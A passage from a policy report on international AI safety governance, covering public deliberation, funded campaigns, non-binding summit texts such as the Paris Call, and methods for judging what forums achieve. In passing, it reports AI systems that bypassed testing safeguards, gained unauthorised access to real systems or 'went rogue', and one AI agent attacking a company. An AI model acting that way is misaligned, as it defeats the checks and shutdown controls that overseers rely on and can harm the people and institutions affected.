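The Colorado group, whose legislators wrote the law, was too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. Dropout can also distort results. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports a national poll with 570 people in the treatment and control groups, of whom 271 completed the final survey. If bored or hostile participants were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would overstate the country's enthusiasm.

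Deliberation won't necessarily create pressure for safety. In both the Swiss and the US–Indian projects, people became more comfortable with AI, at least under certain conditions. The purpose of deliberation is to find out what people think once they know more, so this result isn't a failure. But deliberation produces informed opinion and very little organised demand, because the forty participants go home after four days and no politician has to answer them.

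Organisers can reduce this problem by getting politicians to promise a response before the assembly starts. A minister could agree to reply in writing to every proposal within three months, and a parliamentary committee could agree to question some of the participants. Without such a promise, an assembly may have little effect on policy. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (June 2026) set out recommendations to the Scottish and British governments, but neither is bound to follow them.

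#### Consultations before summits

The simplest form of consultation is an open call for written comments. The UN used one before the Global Dialogue, along with online and in-person meetings. An open call costs little, but it mostly reaches organisations that already know about it. Private discussions are the other extreme. According to ORF America's *The Need for New Deals*, two Indian think tanks and an American partner invited policymakers, technology leaders and experts to a closed meeting in Menlo Park, California, to help shape India's approach to the New Delhi summit. The guests probably had more influence on the summit than many written comments would have had, but the meeting was not open to members of the Indian public, such as patients or farmers.

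Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that public participation should become a permanent part of AI governance, with local deliberation feeding into international talks. One option in Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* is an assembly that reviews the results of an AI summit. That option would suit small states well, because citizens could ask a minister what attending the summit had achieved.

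A worldwide assembly is possible but demanding. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes one on another subject, whose 105 members met online in early 2026 for 14 three-hour sessions, or 42 hours each. Local partners recruited and supported the members, who worked in groups by time zone. That is only about one member for every two countries, so most national politicians could reasonably say that nobody there spoke for their voters.

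Working groups ask for specialists instead. *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) describes three groups that will meet online every month from October 2026 to June 2027 to write proposals for the next Global Dialogue and the Geneva summit. One group covers safety institutes, testing and incident reporting, so the fifteen states could send it their log procedure. The proposals are supposed to start from priorities in Latin America, Africa and Asia. But members are unpaid, so a think tank with salaried staff can take part more easily than a nurse can.

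*Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* finds that governments gradually gave researchers and civil society more access between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but these groups' power over agendas and outcomes remained limited. An organiser can show that a consultation had influence by publishing one thing that changed because of it.

#### Briefings for legislators

A useful briefing takes half an hour and deals with something in the legislator's own district. The briefer might describe how the local hospital would work for a day without its AI system, and leave one page with the name of a person to call. The briefer should say who funds the work and meet the opposition as well as the governing party, because the opposition may be in government when a bill comes up.

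Legislators need something they can do the week after a briefing. For example, one of them could ask the health minister in parliament how many of the ministry's AI contracts include a right to switch the system off. The minister would then have to find out, which may start a small audit. Organisers can judge whether the briefings work by counting the questions legislators ask in the following two months, rather than the number of legislators who praised the briefing.

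It makes sense to brief the legislators' staff separately. If they think hardly any voters care about AI, as most of the congressional staff in the Punchbowl survey seem to, they'll give the meeting to somebody else.

#### Grants to community, labour and faith groups

Unions, churches and parents' associations already have members and meeting rooms, and they are used to acting together. They usually lack someone with the time to learn about AI, but a grant can pay for that person.

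The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* is a good example of a programme to build political interest in AI safety. In early 2025 the institute offered up to $5 million for projects to educate particular groups about AI or organise the wider public. It expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000. Applicants first sent 600 words on their plan, its likely effect and their record, and outside experts reviewed the full proposals.

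Because the institute thought lawmakers felt too little pressure to act, it preferred applicants who would employ professional organisers and had long worked with the group in question. It initially approved only the first year of multi-year projects and made later payments depend on progress.

Its list has fourteen projects, including one that mobilises trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI and others that work with parents, Buddhists, young people and artists. These partners look like a sensible choice, because an established union can keep lobbying long after the grant ends. The projects' locations are less helpful for countries that build no AI, since none of the fourteen summaries mentions a country in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Applications also had to be in English.

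The size of the grants would be a problem in a small state. A nurses' union with 1,500 members who each pay $40 a year collects $60,000 (invented figures). Even the smallest of these grants would be more than its members' dues, and the union might begin to listen more to the funder than to the nurses. A grant of $15,000 for a part-time organiser would be safer and might achieve nearly as much.

### Campaigns with different aims

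*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a broad campaign for human control of AI, protection for children, limits on concentrated power and legal liability for developers. It also calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed it.

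Such a range of supporters is unusual and probably matters more than the number of names on the list. Some organisations appear twice, and one entry is just "Self". A politician should look for the unions and churches that can reach voters in the relevant district.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 percent of 1,004 likely American voters preferred the declaration's general approach and 10 percent preferred the alternative. The institute, which signed the declaration, asked respondents to choose between a package of human control, child protection, privacy and accountability and a package of fast progress, few heavy rules and letting markets decide. Someone who cared only about children had to choose the first, so the 80 percent doesn't show support for each part. The question also didn't mention downsides, such as slower medical research. Respondents still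 supported the ban on superintelligence by a large margin when asked about it alone, with 69 percent agreeing and 9 percent disagreeing.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have made a narrower and more drastic demand for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The case for a moratorium is that if nobody can reliably control the next generation of models, liability laws and incident teams will come too late, so countries should stop building such models until somebody can.

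Critics disagree with these demands for different reasons. Trump considers the warnings false. Delangue doesn't, having seen an AI agent attack his company, but he told the Security Council that people spread fear when they use science-fiction imagery or talk about AI as if it were human, and that fear shouldn't drive decisions. Delangue, whose company makes its money from open models, regards unequal access to powerful AI as the greatest danger and wants more open models so that defenders have the same tools as attackers.

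A moratorium has practical problems too. It would need the United States and China to take part, and the American government rejects far weaker forms of international control. If only the careful countries stopped, the least careful developers would lead. Supporters can answer that governments have changed their minds before, usually after the public did, and that a demand that looks impossible today may make a modest one look reasonable. It is hard to judge how likely this is, because nobody knows how voters would respond to a serious incident.

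For a country without frontier developers, the choice between these campaigns matters less than it seems. Hospitals in Barbados would need backups whether the country supported a moratorium, opposed it or said nothing. But a local group that spends its whole year on the moratorium has no time to ask about backups.

### Who chose the demand?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that rich funders have manufactured the public's interest in it, and campaigners make a similar accusation against companies. Both sides have some evidence. One of the Future of Life Institute's fourteen grants supports work to "normalize an international AI scaling moratorium", and the institute told all applicants to compare their plans with its own position on AI. AI companies helped set up the forum on agents, and GZERO Media notes that Anthropic has backed a political group called Public First Action.

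A group that takes outside money can still be genuine. Organising is work, and without funding it would fall mostly to people who can afford to do it unpaid, such as retired professionals. A funder's involvement doesn't make a demand wrong, but it does affect how much a politician can learn about voters from that demand. The table compares two hypothetical groups in a small state, both of which receive a foreign grant.

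| Sign | A nurses' union | Citizens for Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Members' fees cover most of the campaign | The grant covers all of it |
| Leaders | Nurses elected them before the grant | A consultant from abroad hired them |
| Demands | Backups and fault reports, after a dosing error on a ward | The same words as the funder's petition |
| When the grant ends | A smaller campaign goes on | The website disappears |

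A minister should take the union's letter as evidence of what a few hundred voters want, and the other group's letter as an argument to consider on its merits. Real cases are usually less clear. The German and Greek unions in the institute's programme have their own members and leaders, but they joined a project whose theme the funder had approved. A new group may have no local money because it is new, so it is fairer to reassess it after two years.

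A quick way to tell whether a group's demand is its own is to ask its leaders where they disagree with their funder. Leaders of a nurses' group, for example, might say that the funder worries about superintelligence, while they want somebody to answer the emergency number on a Sunday. If the leaders can't think of any disagreement, the demand probably came from the funder.

Funders can do a good deal to avoid the charge by publishing the amount and conditions of each grant, requiring a small local contribution, and paying for an organiser while letting the members vote on what to ask for. The members may then choose to focus on job losses rather than frontier AI, and a funder who cares mainly about frontier AI has to decide whether the work is still worth funding.

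## Turning discussion into commitments

A health minister with a nurses' union behind her can get a law passed at home, but that law won't make a developer in another country hand over its logs. For that, she needs a promise from someone she doesn't control. Most forums produce a document instead, and these documents vary widely in how binding they are.

### Six kinds of outcome document

The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

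| Form | What holds people to it | What it costs to obtain | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | Nothing; only the chair has agreed to it | A few weeks of drafting | Participants are still finding out where they disagree |
| Call to action | The conveners' reputation; the people they address have promised nothing | Days or weeks | The matter is urgent and negotiators would weaken the text |
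| Signed declaration | Embarrassment, if a signatory ignores it | Weeks or months of bargaining, and weaker wording for each reluctant signatory | A small group wants to show support and attract others |
| Dated pledge with money | A sum and a deadline that an auditor can check | Approval from a finance ministry or a company board before the meeting | One government or company can act without waiting for the rest |
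| Standing body | Staff and a work plan that outlast the meeting | Yearly contributions, and agreement on who belongs | The work has to be repeated, such as testing each new model |
| Treaty | International law, for the states that ratify it | Years of negotiation, then ratification at home | No state will act unless the others are bound too |

Commitments can be ranked only roughly by strength. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, distinguishes how strongly a text obliges its parties, how precise it is, and how far the parties let somebody else interpret and enforce it. A treaty can be strong on obligation and still be vague. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. A pledge of $200,000 for one laboratory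 may change more than a treaty of this kind.

Governments often choose non-binding commitments deliberately. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) points out that non-binding texts are quicker to agree and easier to revise as governments learn more. That matters for AI because a rule written for the models of 2026 could be out of date before parliaments ratified it.

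Suppose the fifteen small states can get a dated pledge on bank logs within six months. Twelve sign, half keep their word, and each of those keeps it for four years, until an election. A treaty would take four years, with a 60 percent chance of success, and eight states would ratify it. (All these figures are invented.) Counting the years in which a country has a working log procedure:

- Pledge: 12 × 0.5 × 4 = 24 country-years
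- Treaty, over the first five years: 0.6 × 8 × 1 = 4.8 country-years
- Treaty, over fifteen years: 0.6 × 8 × 11 = 52.8 country-years

The pledge is better for a government that expects attacks soon, and the treaty is better for one that wants protection in the 2030s. The states could make the pledge now while they negotiate the treaty, though ministers who already have a pledge to show may lose interest in the treaty.

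### A test for any sentence

A draft can look impressive and commit nobody. Delegates can check any sentence in it by asking five questions.

- Who will act? The answer should be an office that somebody can telephone.
- What will they do? An outsider should be able to see whether they have done it.
- By when?
- With what money?
- Who checks? It should be someone other than the person acting, with access to the evidence.

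"Participants recognise the importance of sharing information on serious incidents" doesn't specify who must act, what they must do, when they must start, who will pay or how compliance will be checked. A commitment that specifies all five would be: "From 1 September 2027, each company that signs will give a central bank its logs within 24 hours of a request, at the company's own expense. The central banks' auditors will make one unannounced request a quarter and publish the result."

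The quickest way to find the commitments in a forum's statement is to check its verbs. Governments make a promise when they say they "will" do something, but usually not when they "encourage" it. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), for example, encourages "all relevant actors" to provide "context-appropriate transparency", which lets each company decide whether it is a relevant actor and what transparency is appropriate.

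A commitment can fully pass the test and still be useless. For example, a ministry could promise to print 500 posters by March for $2,000 and have an auditor count them. It is also unfair to apply the test to a statement of principle, unless somebody is presenting the principle as a commitment.

### The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, nine weeks after the Geneva meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces.

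1. AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, so sustained investment and cooperation are "essential".
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive platform for working together.

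The list contains no commitments when judged by the five questions. The co-chairs did not say who should invest, how much, or who must consider children's rights. The UN is the only body with a task, which is to keep convening meetings.

Some of this was inevitable because governments had not negotiated the summary. If the co-chairs had invented commitments, they would have lost the speakers' trust.

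None of the four areas includes misuse or loss of control, although safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes. Disagreement among the 163 delegations is a more likely explanation than indifference, since the September call by Norway and Finland, described below, shows that many governments care about frontier risk.

Child protection would be the easiest area for a commitment, because nearly everyone supports it and many countries already have an authority responsible for it. Governments could agree, for instance, that by 1 March 2027 each would name an office where parents can report harmful chatbots, fund it from the existing child protection budget, and let a children's charity test it with ten reports a year.

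### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, in person and online. UN officials had expected about 150 participants, but Tan reports that more than 250 came. According to Global Issues, the officials expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, members of the UN scientific panel, industry leaders, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's Brad Smith sent video messages.

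One roundtable covered access, inclusion and languages, because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. The organisers had kept military uses off the agenda, but Guterres raised them in a conversation with Mottley and called machines that choose whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable".

The organisers decided beforehand not to negotiate a text and said they expected calls to action and pledges instead. This saved months of work. It probably also made it easier for Americans and Chinese to attend, because they did not have to accept or refuse any wording. The drawback is that no government had to accept anything.

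#### What Guterres urged and what governments accepted

At the close, Guterres called on UN member states to start discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that need help applying them. Xinhua reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

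Three days earlier, Gill, his envoy, had described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure, not as a treaty or regulation. Most of the list fits that description. A shared testing method, for example, can be voluntary guidance, like the AI risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. Independent oversight of advanced models is harder to fit in, because an overseer needs access to the models. Developers could refuse that access unless it were compulsory, and making it compulsory would be regulation.

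Governments accepted much less. The summit issued the "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which, according to Xinhua, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. That account names four very broad groups and one action, but no date, amount or anyone to check progress. A news agency's summary may leave out details, so anyone relying on the Call should apply the five questions to its full text. Even if every sentence passed, the Call would still be a request from the conveners and would not bind any of the governments attending.

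Guterres's request does better, since it has an actor (the member states), a product and a deadline. But no government is reported to have accepted the deadline, and Guterres leaves office five weeks after setting it. A year is also short by UN standards. Member states agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and took until August 2025 to settle how the two would work.

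Because nobody had negotiated an outcome, participants could each interpret the summit differently. Mottley reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finland's transport and communications ministry thought the main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. These interpretations are compatible, but they are too general for a finance ministry to base a budget on.

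#### Regional pools of computing power

Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. The published accounts include no definition of "basic".

It isn't hard to make the proposal more definite. Suppose fifteen states rented 100 processors around the clock at $2.50 an hour each (an invented price):

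- Yearly cost: 100 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 ≈ $2.2 million
- Share for each state: about $146,000

A pledge could then state the start date, the $2.2 million and which agency signs the lease. It would also add to governance capacity if it reserved a tenth of the hours for safety tests and required the agency to publish who had used the rest. Without those terms, a sponsor could donate ten old processors and claim to have set up the pool.

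#### Mottley's power to cut off a model

Mottley wants the power to end an AI service to be a condition of its sale. She said at the summit that small states often get no chance to influence the rules that affect them, and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

A "kill switch" can mean a buyer's power to stop using a model, a government's power to order a supplier to cut off everyone in the country, or a developer's power to shut the model down everywhere. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", American lawmakers sought the power to order dangerous AI tools turned off quickly, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The British government rejected calls for a switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).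 The objection in Hale's headline is that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems built in America.

That is a fair objection to relying on a national switch for protection against loss of control, but it doesn't apply to a ministry that wants to stop a faulty system in its own hospitals, which is closer to what Mottley asked for. Of everything discussed at Bridgetown, this needs an international forum least. A government could announce now that from 1 July 2027 it will sign no AI contract unless the supplier can end the service within an hour of an order from a named official, and that the audit office will test this every year at the supplier's expense. This commitment passes all five questions, and a court can enforce it once it is in a contract.

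### The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call

Two texts from the same autumn deal much more directly with frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text of one, which the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The signatories referred to AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and made three requests.

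They asked companies to develop safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

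The request about evaluations is the most useful to a country that builds no AI, because it would give a health ministry in Barbados grounds to ask Norway or Finland for a tester. The request to companies is weaker than it looks, because no company signed the call and a test is mandatory only if a law requires it. The governments were asking companies to do voluntarily what the governments could require by law.

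Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November, which about 50 people attended in person or by video. The Élysée published the host's version as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the text on Government.nl, with a list of signatories, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Companies signed the Call alongside governments. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, even during training or internal use. Governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments also committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

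Other passages commit signatories to much less. On a shared system for reporting incidents, signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in a sentence that also includes the qualifier "as appropriate".

Two details could help small states. The signatories recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". That covers Mottley's hacked bank if the losses are big enough. They also committed to complying with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A small state with no testers could therefore recognise another country's standard and ask Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI, which all signed, to meet it.

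Signatory counts changed within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed one more country for the Norwegian-Finnish call than the call's own count the day before. The earliest list of signatories to the Paris Call is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call | Source |
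|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | – | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | – | Stanciuc |
| 9 November | – | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society and research bodies | Prime Minister of Canada |
| 10 November | – | 9 countries, 9 companies | Government.nl |
| 20 November | 32 countries and the Commission | 17 countries, 10 developers | Global Issues |
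| 23 November | – | 18 heads of state or government, 11 AI leaders | allAfrica, quoting Macron |

The two columns can't be added together because, of the six countries that signed in Paris on the first day, all but France had been on the Norwegian-Finnish list since September. The company count is also uncertain because the Japanese developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but missing from the Dutch one a day later.

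Even the wording varied, with the French and Dutch versions including "verification" among the areas that urgently need results and the Canadian version omitting it. Canada first posted its page about an hour before the Élysée did, so it may have used an earlier draft. One official copy with a dated list of signatories would be a modest improvement for a text that is supposed to commit people.

Which countries and companies have not signed matters more than how many have. Neither the United States nor China was on the Norwegian-Finnish list in September. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting but the United States did not sign, and that China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. *AI companies make safety promise at Seoul summit* (B360, 2024) reports that Google and Meta had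 joined a similar commitment in Seoul in 2024, when they and other companies promised to shut down their most advanced systems if they could not control the most extreme risks. No Latin American or Caribbean country appears on the September list or the Dutch list of 10 November, though some may have joined later.

The next table applies the test to one of the firmest passages in each text.

| Text | Passage | Who | By when | Money | Who checks |
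|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Test models before release | Companies, none of which signed | No date | None | Independent evaluators |
| Paris Call | Build mechanisms to shut models down | Developers that signed | No date | None, though developers would presumably pay | Nobody for this promise; national authorities oversee compliance with safety standards |

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. This is a serious gap because the signatories did not agree how dangerous a model has to be before it must be shut down. A developer that has built a shutdown mechanism has therefore kept its promise even if it never uses it.

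### The dispute over voluntary texts

Critics of voluntary texts think their time has passed. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and affected communities had documented many of AI's harms before the Global Dialogue existed, so the main problem is no longer a lack of discussion. They want the Dialogue to separate well-documented harms from questions that still need deliberation, and to develop mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for those harms.

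Civil society groups that attended the 2023 Bletchley summit asked governments to regulate well-established harms, such as those from automated systems that decide who gets social benefits, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement. With less than four weeks left, there is no such agreement.

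Defenders answer that a universal forum has to find common ground first. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including everyone, which also makes it hard to agree on anything of substance. Pushing for obligations too early might drive out the states whose consent matters most. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought many delegates at Bletchley would have refused to sign anything more detailed, but she also expected the declaration to have no real effect on how countries regulate AI (Tech Brew, 2023).

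Whether a country should wait for global consensus depends largely on the harm. A health ministry can ban a faulty dosing system by itself, so waiting would be an excuse. Critics are right about harms of this kind, but the remedy is mostly national law, and the Dialogue could help by circulating a model clause. Aneja and Gupta similarly ask the Dialogue to equip regulators with procurement standards and ways to report incidents.

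For loss of control, defenders have the better case, because obligations would achieve little without the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) recommends that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and he thinks Britain needs both countries' support. The G20 is small enough to negotiate in, but Barbados is not a member.

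*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House in March 2026, is more pessimistic. It argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If so, a voluntary text could still be useful as a draft. Ministers meeting soon after a crisis would probably adopt whatever text was ready, so it would help if lawyers had already debated its definitions.

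The worst outcome would be a voluntary agreement that delays a binding one because companies can tell legislators they have already made commitments. Signatories can guard against this by writing the next step into the agreement. For example, they could agree that if, by December 2027, fewer than eight of the ten companies have answered a test request within 24 hours, each government will introduce a bill requiring companies to meet that deadline. Companies might refuse to sign, but governments would then learn how serious the companies' offer was.

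### What has to happen before New York

The second Global Dialogue opens on 3 May 2027, and its two days won't be enough for governments to agree on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the months before it will determine whether broad participation leads to political agreement. From early December, governments have about 21 weeks to prepare.

#### A named owner

Each proposal needs one person responsible for advancing it. The Bridgetown framework will lose its best-known sponsor when Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a state that wants it should ask the next Secretary-General in January who is responsible for it. If the Secretary-General names no one, a group of states can appoint its own coordinator.

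On a smaller scale, Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Its minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, can then pursue the September call through a year of meetings that would take place anyway. A Caribbean government could do the same the next time it chairs a regional body.

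#### A budget line

The UN has to run the Dialogue within its existing resources, so work between sessions needs money from elsewhere. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the first Dialogue's safety discussion, call for a dedicated trust fund to pay for participation, like the one that supports the UN climate panel, among other steps.

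The sums can be small. For the fifteen states and their log procedure, five months of preparation might cost (in invented figures):

- Coordinator for five months, at $100,000 a year: about $42,000
- Lawyer for 20 days at $800: $16,000
- Two online drills: $10,000
- Translation: $4,000
- Total: $72,000, or $4,800 for each state

That costs little more than sending one extra official to New York, and is probably a better use of the money. It should still have its own budget line, because a coordinator who depends on money left over in March may have nothing to work with.

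#### Interim meetings

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora write that the UN's scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to one another, and they want the panel's evidence to have a formal channel into the Dialogue before May. An interim meeting could provide that channel with little effort. For example, three panel members might spend an hour answering written questions from governments and publish the answers the same week.

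They also want the UN to assemble a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the Seoul commitments and the standards engineers use. This is sensible, since governments have already accepted much of the wording. A few countries could then try the baseline in shared regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators already run joint trials of this kind. Small states could use such a pilot to find out whether two countries can rely on each other's tests before anyone proposes that all 193 UN members do so.

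Aneja and Gupta want recurring regional meetings with the mandate and resources to shape the Dialogue's priorities, instead of one-off consultations. A region could hold perhaps three in the 21 weeks left. The first could choose a single request, the second could consider objections from companies and larger states, and the third could decide who will present the request in New York.

#### A public progress table

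A table on a public web page lets journalists and unions see what is late without asking anyone's permission. In late April, the one for the log procedure might look like this:

| Promise | Owner | Due | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact who answers at night | Each central bank | 15 January | Unannounced call | 13 of 15 done |
| Reply to the draft procedure | Ten AI companies | 15 March | Published letters | 6 of 10 done |
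| Run a drill on a bank attack | Coordinator | 10 April | Hours taken to get the logs | Late |
| Send a one-page text to the co-chairs | Coordinator | 20 April | The text itself | Done |

Someone other than the coordinator, such as an audit office or a university, should fill in the last column. Missed promises should stay in the table with their original dates, because owners will be tempted to move a deadline and report that as progress. The page should name the four companies that haven't replied and leave room for their reasons, which may be good.

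## Assessing what a forum achieved

By late 2027, the progress table for the log procedure might show that all ten companies now answer requests within a day. That would help the banks, but the forum might not have caused the improvement, since a new law in California or a frightening attack could have had the same effect. An assessor therefore has to find out what changed, and then how much of it would have happened without the forum.

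### Five steps, starting before the forum

The work should begin before the meeting, because some of the evidence can't be collected afterwards. For the fifteen states, the steps would be:

1. State the intended change. The convener writes it down in one sentence, such as "By September 2028, at least eight of the ten companies will hand over logs within 24 hours." Otherwise, the organisers can pick whichever result looks best later.
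2. Record a baseline. Before the forum, the central banks send each company a test request and time the answer. If four companies already answer within a day, the forum can take credit for six at most.
3. Choose indicators. The output might be a published procedure, the outcome the hours each company takes to answer, and the impact the money customers lose in an attack.
4. Collect evidence at set dates, such as six, twelve and twenty-four months after the meeting. An assessor who can choose the date can wait for a good month.
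5. Test rival explanations. If a Californian law made the companies faster, they should have speeded up when it took effect, and for banks in countries outside the forum too.

Fixed dates matter especially for AI companies, which often revise their policies. In *Published company policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. An assessment of the policy therefore means little unless it gives the version number.

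Like the progress table, the assessment needs an outsider, and the convener should agree beforehand to publish a bad result.

### Good and misleading indicators

The indicators that are easiest to count are often the least informative. The table gives one good indicator and one misleading one for each stage between holding a forum and reducing risk.

| Stage | Good indicator | Misleading indicator | Why it misleads |
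|---|---|---|---|
| Forum (output) | The regulators and company lawyers who have to run the procedure helped to write it | Attendance | A crowd may contain nobody who can act |
| Shared understanding (outcome) | Officials classify the same test incidents more alike than before | Satisfaction scores | People can enjoy a meeting and misunderstand one another |
| Political interest at home (outcome) | Legislators ask ministers about logs without prompting from the organisers | Speeches that mention AI | Opponents of regulation mention it too |
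| Commitment (outcome) | Promises with an owner, a date and a budget | Number of signatures | Weak wording attracts more signatures |
| Governance capacity (outcome) | Hours taken to get logs in an unannounced test | Officials trained | They may have moved to other jobs |
| Lower risk (impact) | Losses in attacks of similar sophistication | Number of reported incidents | Better reporting makes the number rise |

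The last row can mislead even a careful ministry. A hypothetical country that has ten AI incidents a year and learns of 20 percent of them records two. If, after the forum, it has eight incidents and learns of 75 percent, it records six. The official count has tripled even though incidents fell by a fifth. An assessor can reduce the problem by counting only incidents too large to hide, such as those that closed a bank for a day, though a small state may have none in most years.

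### Three methods and their limits

#### Scoring pledges

The simplest method is to list what participants promised and check whether they did it. Suppose a forum yields 20 pledges. Fourteen are specific enough to check, and participants keep nine of those, but they had already planned four of the nine before the forum. The organisers could report any of three success rates:

- 9 ÷ 14 = 64 percent. How often did participants keep a pledge that somebody could check?
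- 9 ÷ 20 = 45 percent. How many of all the forum's pledges did participants demonstrably keep?
- (9 − 4) ÷ 20 = 25 percent. How many of the pledges led to something that nobody had already planned?

A bank regulator deciding whether to rely on a company's next specific promise needs the 64 percent figure, while a journalist assessing the value of the forum's whole list needs the 45 percent figure. The 25 percent figure is the most useful for a donor deciding whether to fund another forum, because it comes closest to measuring what the forum added.

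Vague wording can also raise this rate, because it counts only pledges that can be checked. If participants had worded two of the five broken pledges too loosely to check, the rate would have risen from 64 percent to 75 percent (9 ÷ 12) without anyone doing more.

Even the 25 percent is an estimate. Ministries often drop plans, so a public promise may have saved two of the four plans that already existed, which would raise the figure to 35 percent. But some of the five new actions might have happened anyway after the next attack, which would lower it. The count also gives a webinar the same weight as a permanent incident team.

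A high compliance score can mean that participants promised little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the governments would have done anyway.

Scorers also have to decide what counts as keeping a promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to check whether an AI company follows its own safety policy. A reviewer can (1) grade the promises as written, (2) turn them into specific controls and check each one, as auditors do in finance, or (3) grade how mature the company's processes are. The first method leaves a lot open to interpretation. The second suits the log procedure best, because "answers within 24 hours" is already a control.

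#### Tracing a decision back to the forum

An assessor can also start from a decision, such as a Barbadian law on access to logs, and work backwards through drafts, emails and interviews, a method political scientists call process tracing. If the clause was already in a draft from the year before the forum, the forum didn't produce it. A cabinet paper that copies the forum's wording, including a spelling mistake, can be strong evidence that the forum played a role.

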